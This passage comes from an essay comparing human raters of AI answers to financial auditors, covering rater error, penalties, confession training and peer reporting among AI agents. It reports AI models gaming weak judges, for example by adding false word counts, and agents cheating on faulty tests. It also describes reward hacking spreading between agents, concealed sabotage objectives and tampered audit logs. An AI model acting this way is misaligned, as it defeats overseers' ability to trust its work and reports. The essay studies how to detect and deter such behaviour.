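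One likely reason is that people find it hard to doubt a system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it was hard to help judges who had seen such a system's output. Auditors are in a similar position if they hear the sales director's explanation before forming their own view.

Even raters who notice an error may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including errors the researchers had planted. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. But they changed only 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17 percent they changed where it was right. Some audit seniors in the earlier experiment likewise recognized a warning sign but asked for no more tests.

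Another approach is to have people and AI judge separately and then choose between their judgments, for example by how confident each is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) proposes combining this with assistance, but acknowledges that people struggle to add value when AI raters already do better. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two sources alone.

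### Earlier comparisons with auditing

Most published comparisons with financial auditing concern audits of AI companies, not ratings of individual answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes inspiration from financial auditing and likens the reports that developers publish about their models to financial statements, but it also warns that AI audits could develop their own expectation gap. *Auditing of AI* (2024) draws on Michael Power's view of the financial audit as a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. A high approval rate from raters could offer the same kind of comfort.

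*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) is closer to the raters' position. It applies the inspection game to one AI model that solves tasks and another that audits the answers.

Others make a broader comparison with the economics of hiring an agent whose work one can't fully observe. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses this theory and the law of agency to analyze AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that agents can profit from what their employers can't see, but thinks the same research doesn't support predictions of AI catastrophe.

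Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson respond in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* that these findings don't transfer easily to AI, partly because economists rarely model agents more intelligent than the people they work for. Findings about auditing call for the same caution. The pump company's managers know their business better than the auditor does, but they have roughly the same abilities, whereas a rater may have to judge a proof or program that they could never have written.

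### Evidence and habits

Auditors work mostly from records the company keeps. Raters often depend on the model in the same way, because it supplies the answer, the reasons and the references. An invented reference can support a wrong answer, much as a forged invoice supports a false entry in the ledger. If an AI agent has carried out a task, the main evidence may be its own account of the work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that the logs used to audit an AI agent usually come from the system being audited, and that the agent, its provider or its host could alter them.

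Models have more opportunity than managers to learn a checker's habits. The pump company's finance chief sees one audit a year and has to guess what the auditor looked at. During training, a program built to imitate raters scores thousands of a model's answers. The model can therefore adapt to habits that the raters don't know they have, such as trusting any answer that includes statistics.

But developers can change their checks more freely than auditors can. They can bring in new raters or rewrite the instructions between rounds of training, and they can keep some tests out of training. Auditors need the client's cooperation to get into a warehouse, even for a surprise inspection.

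### Checks that auditors can't make

A rater can ask a model the same question ten times, change the wording or remove a hint, whereas an auditor can't rerun the pump company's year to see whether the same sales appear. If the model's answers disagree, at least some are wrong. Raters can also run a program on new inputs or have software check every step of a formal proof, although someone still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

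These checks can be much stronger than a second look at a company's papers. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' study came with an average of 34 official tests, which caught faulty programs that had passed the student raters' few tests. The raters were misled partly because they had only ten minutes and had to write the tests themselves.

Asking a model again helps less with errors that training has made systematic, because the model will probably repeat them. A different model may also share the mistake. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of two AI models had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, much as an auditor's letter to a bank is a weak check if the company supplied the address. For advice, plans and forecasts, there may be no test to run, so the rater is in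 the same position as an auditor judging an estimate of future warranty claims.

Raters also judge whole answers, so they mostly avoid the gaps that sampling and materiality thresholds leave in audits. But they still have to recognize errors, just as an auditor whose sample includes a forged invoice still has to recognize the forgery. Raters can also judge a whole answer without checking all the evidence for it. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), or perhaps 3,700 words. The raters had three minutes, but most people would need about 15 to read that much.

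Finally, researchers can plant flaws in AI answers and count how many a rater finds, which they can't do with frauds at listed companies. This lets them measure the detection rate for the planted flaws directly, without waiting for an event like the collapse of Arthur Andersen.

### False alarms

An auditor who follows up a doubt and finds nothing may get a worse performance review for it. Raters usually risk less, because they have no client to lose and would spend ten extra minutes rather than the 100 hours in the earlier example of an audit investigation. But raters who earn a fixed sum per answer lose money by working slowly.

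Suspicion is also more often justified when flaws are common. In the earlier example, seven of eight investigations found nothing because only 2 percent of clients had a fraud. If 20 percent of AI answers are flawed and a warning sign is equally reliable, the result is quite different:

- flawed answers with the sign: 200 × 70% = 140
- correct answers with the sign: 800 × 10% = 80
- chance that an answer with the sign is flawed: 140 ÷ (140 + 80) = 64%

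This advantage shrinks as models improve. Once only 2 percent of answers are flawed, seven of eight suspicions are again wrong, and raters may learn to stop checking, as auditors do.

A rater's false alarms do a kind of harm that an auditor's don't. If a rater rejects a correct but unusual answer, training makes the model less likely to give such answers. Telling raters to reject anything doubtful could therefore produce a model that avoids true but unfamiliar claims.

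### Penalties without fear

The pump company's chief executive knows that the sales are invented and may go to prison if someone finds out. Fear of prison can prevent fraud even when the chance of being caught is small. A model can invent a reference during training without a motive or any fear of a penalty, and ratings change it only through the penalties and rewards that training actually applies.

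Deterrence therefore works differently for a model than for a manager, who can take a rare penalty into account in advance. A flaw that raters never catch is rewarded every time, whatever the penalty. If a flawed answer earns 1 point when raters accept it and they catch 10 percent of flaws, the inspection game formula gives a break-even penalty of 9 points. A penalty that large would also fall on correct answers that raters reject by mistake, and might teach the model to avoid difficult questions.

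Developers do have one advantage in that they can immediately penalize every flaw they catch, without a trial or the risk of losing a client.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* describes a setting in which harsher penalties need not reduce violations, as in the earlier inspection game. One remedy it proposes is to review a hidden random sample of answers that the auditing model did not flag. This lets someone other than the auditor see missed errors, as the repeat checks in Gujarat did.

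*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reports more encouraging results from experiments with AI agents. Random checks of a few claims kept outcomes about as safe as full checks did, apparently because agents that expected a check reported more carefully. But those checks tested claims against explicit rules, and making checks random doesn't help when they can't detect the flaw.

### What could play the part of a tip

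Tips expose more known frauds than any other detection method because some people already know what happened. Similarly, when an AI model cheats on a task, the model itself may be the best source of information about it.

OpenAI tested this by training a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to write "confessions". According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model writes an answer, then a report on whether it followed each instruction. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and an admission doesn't lower the answer's score. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "anonymous tip line". The model can keep the reward it got by cheating and get another for admitting it, whereas employees often lose their jobs for speaking up.

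They argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. If a lie would fool the judge half the time, the model does better by confessing as long as the judge can verify a true confession more than half the time. The model can often show easily how it cheated, and the judge can check one specific admission more easily than search an entire answer for faults.

One experiment supports this. The researchers trained the model to write sentences of exact lengths against a weak judge that was bad at counting words, and the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. During training, the judge became less accurate at assessing the answers but more accurate at assessing the confessions, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures. But a wrong word count is easy to confirm once someone points it out, which might not be true of a subtle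 error in a medical argument.

In OpenAI's main result, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases across all tests. That percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehavior it confessed to depends on how often it misbehaved. The model would have confessed to 78 percent of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, but to only 27 percent if it misbehaved in 6 percent. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 tests.

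Most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This limits how much confessions can help raters. A warehouse worker can report a missing delivery because they know it never arrived. A model that has learned to write convincing arguments may have no record that one of them is wrong, so it would have nothing to confess. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and has used it only in small-scale training.

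Training models to admit factual errors may also make them more likely to confess to serious matters. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models this way and found that, when questioned later, they were more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even when instructed to conceal them.

A model could instead report on other models, as employees report on colleagues. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) put AI agents in teams and gave them programming tasks with one faulty test, so that they could pass every test only by cheating. In some teams, a scripted teammate admitted in the group chat that it had cheated. Anthropic's two Claude models mentioned this in 87 to 97 percent of their final reports, compared with 0 to 20 percent for the five models from other developers.

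The Claude models never cheated in this experiment, while the other five models cheated in most of their attempts. The models whose own work most needed checking were therefore the least likely to report other agents. Telling the agents that a human auditor would read the chat did not reliably increase reporting. The test was also easy, because the scripted teammate had openly admitted cheating.

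*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying agents a bounty for verified reports, somewhat like the SEC's rewards for tips. Someone would still have to verify the reports, and agents that can write them with almost no effort could produce far more useless ones than the two people who sent the SEC 12,000 tips.

The timing of a warning also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on programming tasks with a faulty test. In one experiment, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

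Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if no one had yet approved the cheat. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But in another experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20 percent if the record showed no verdict. Rejecting a cheat didn't fully undo its influence on other agents either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that honest agents' warnings reach the team before that decision.
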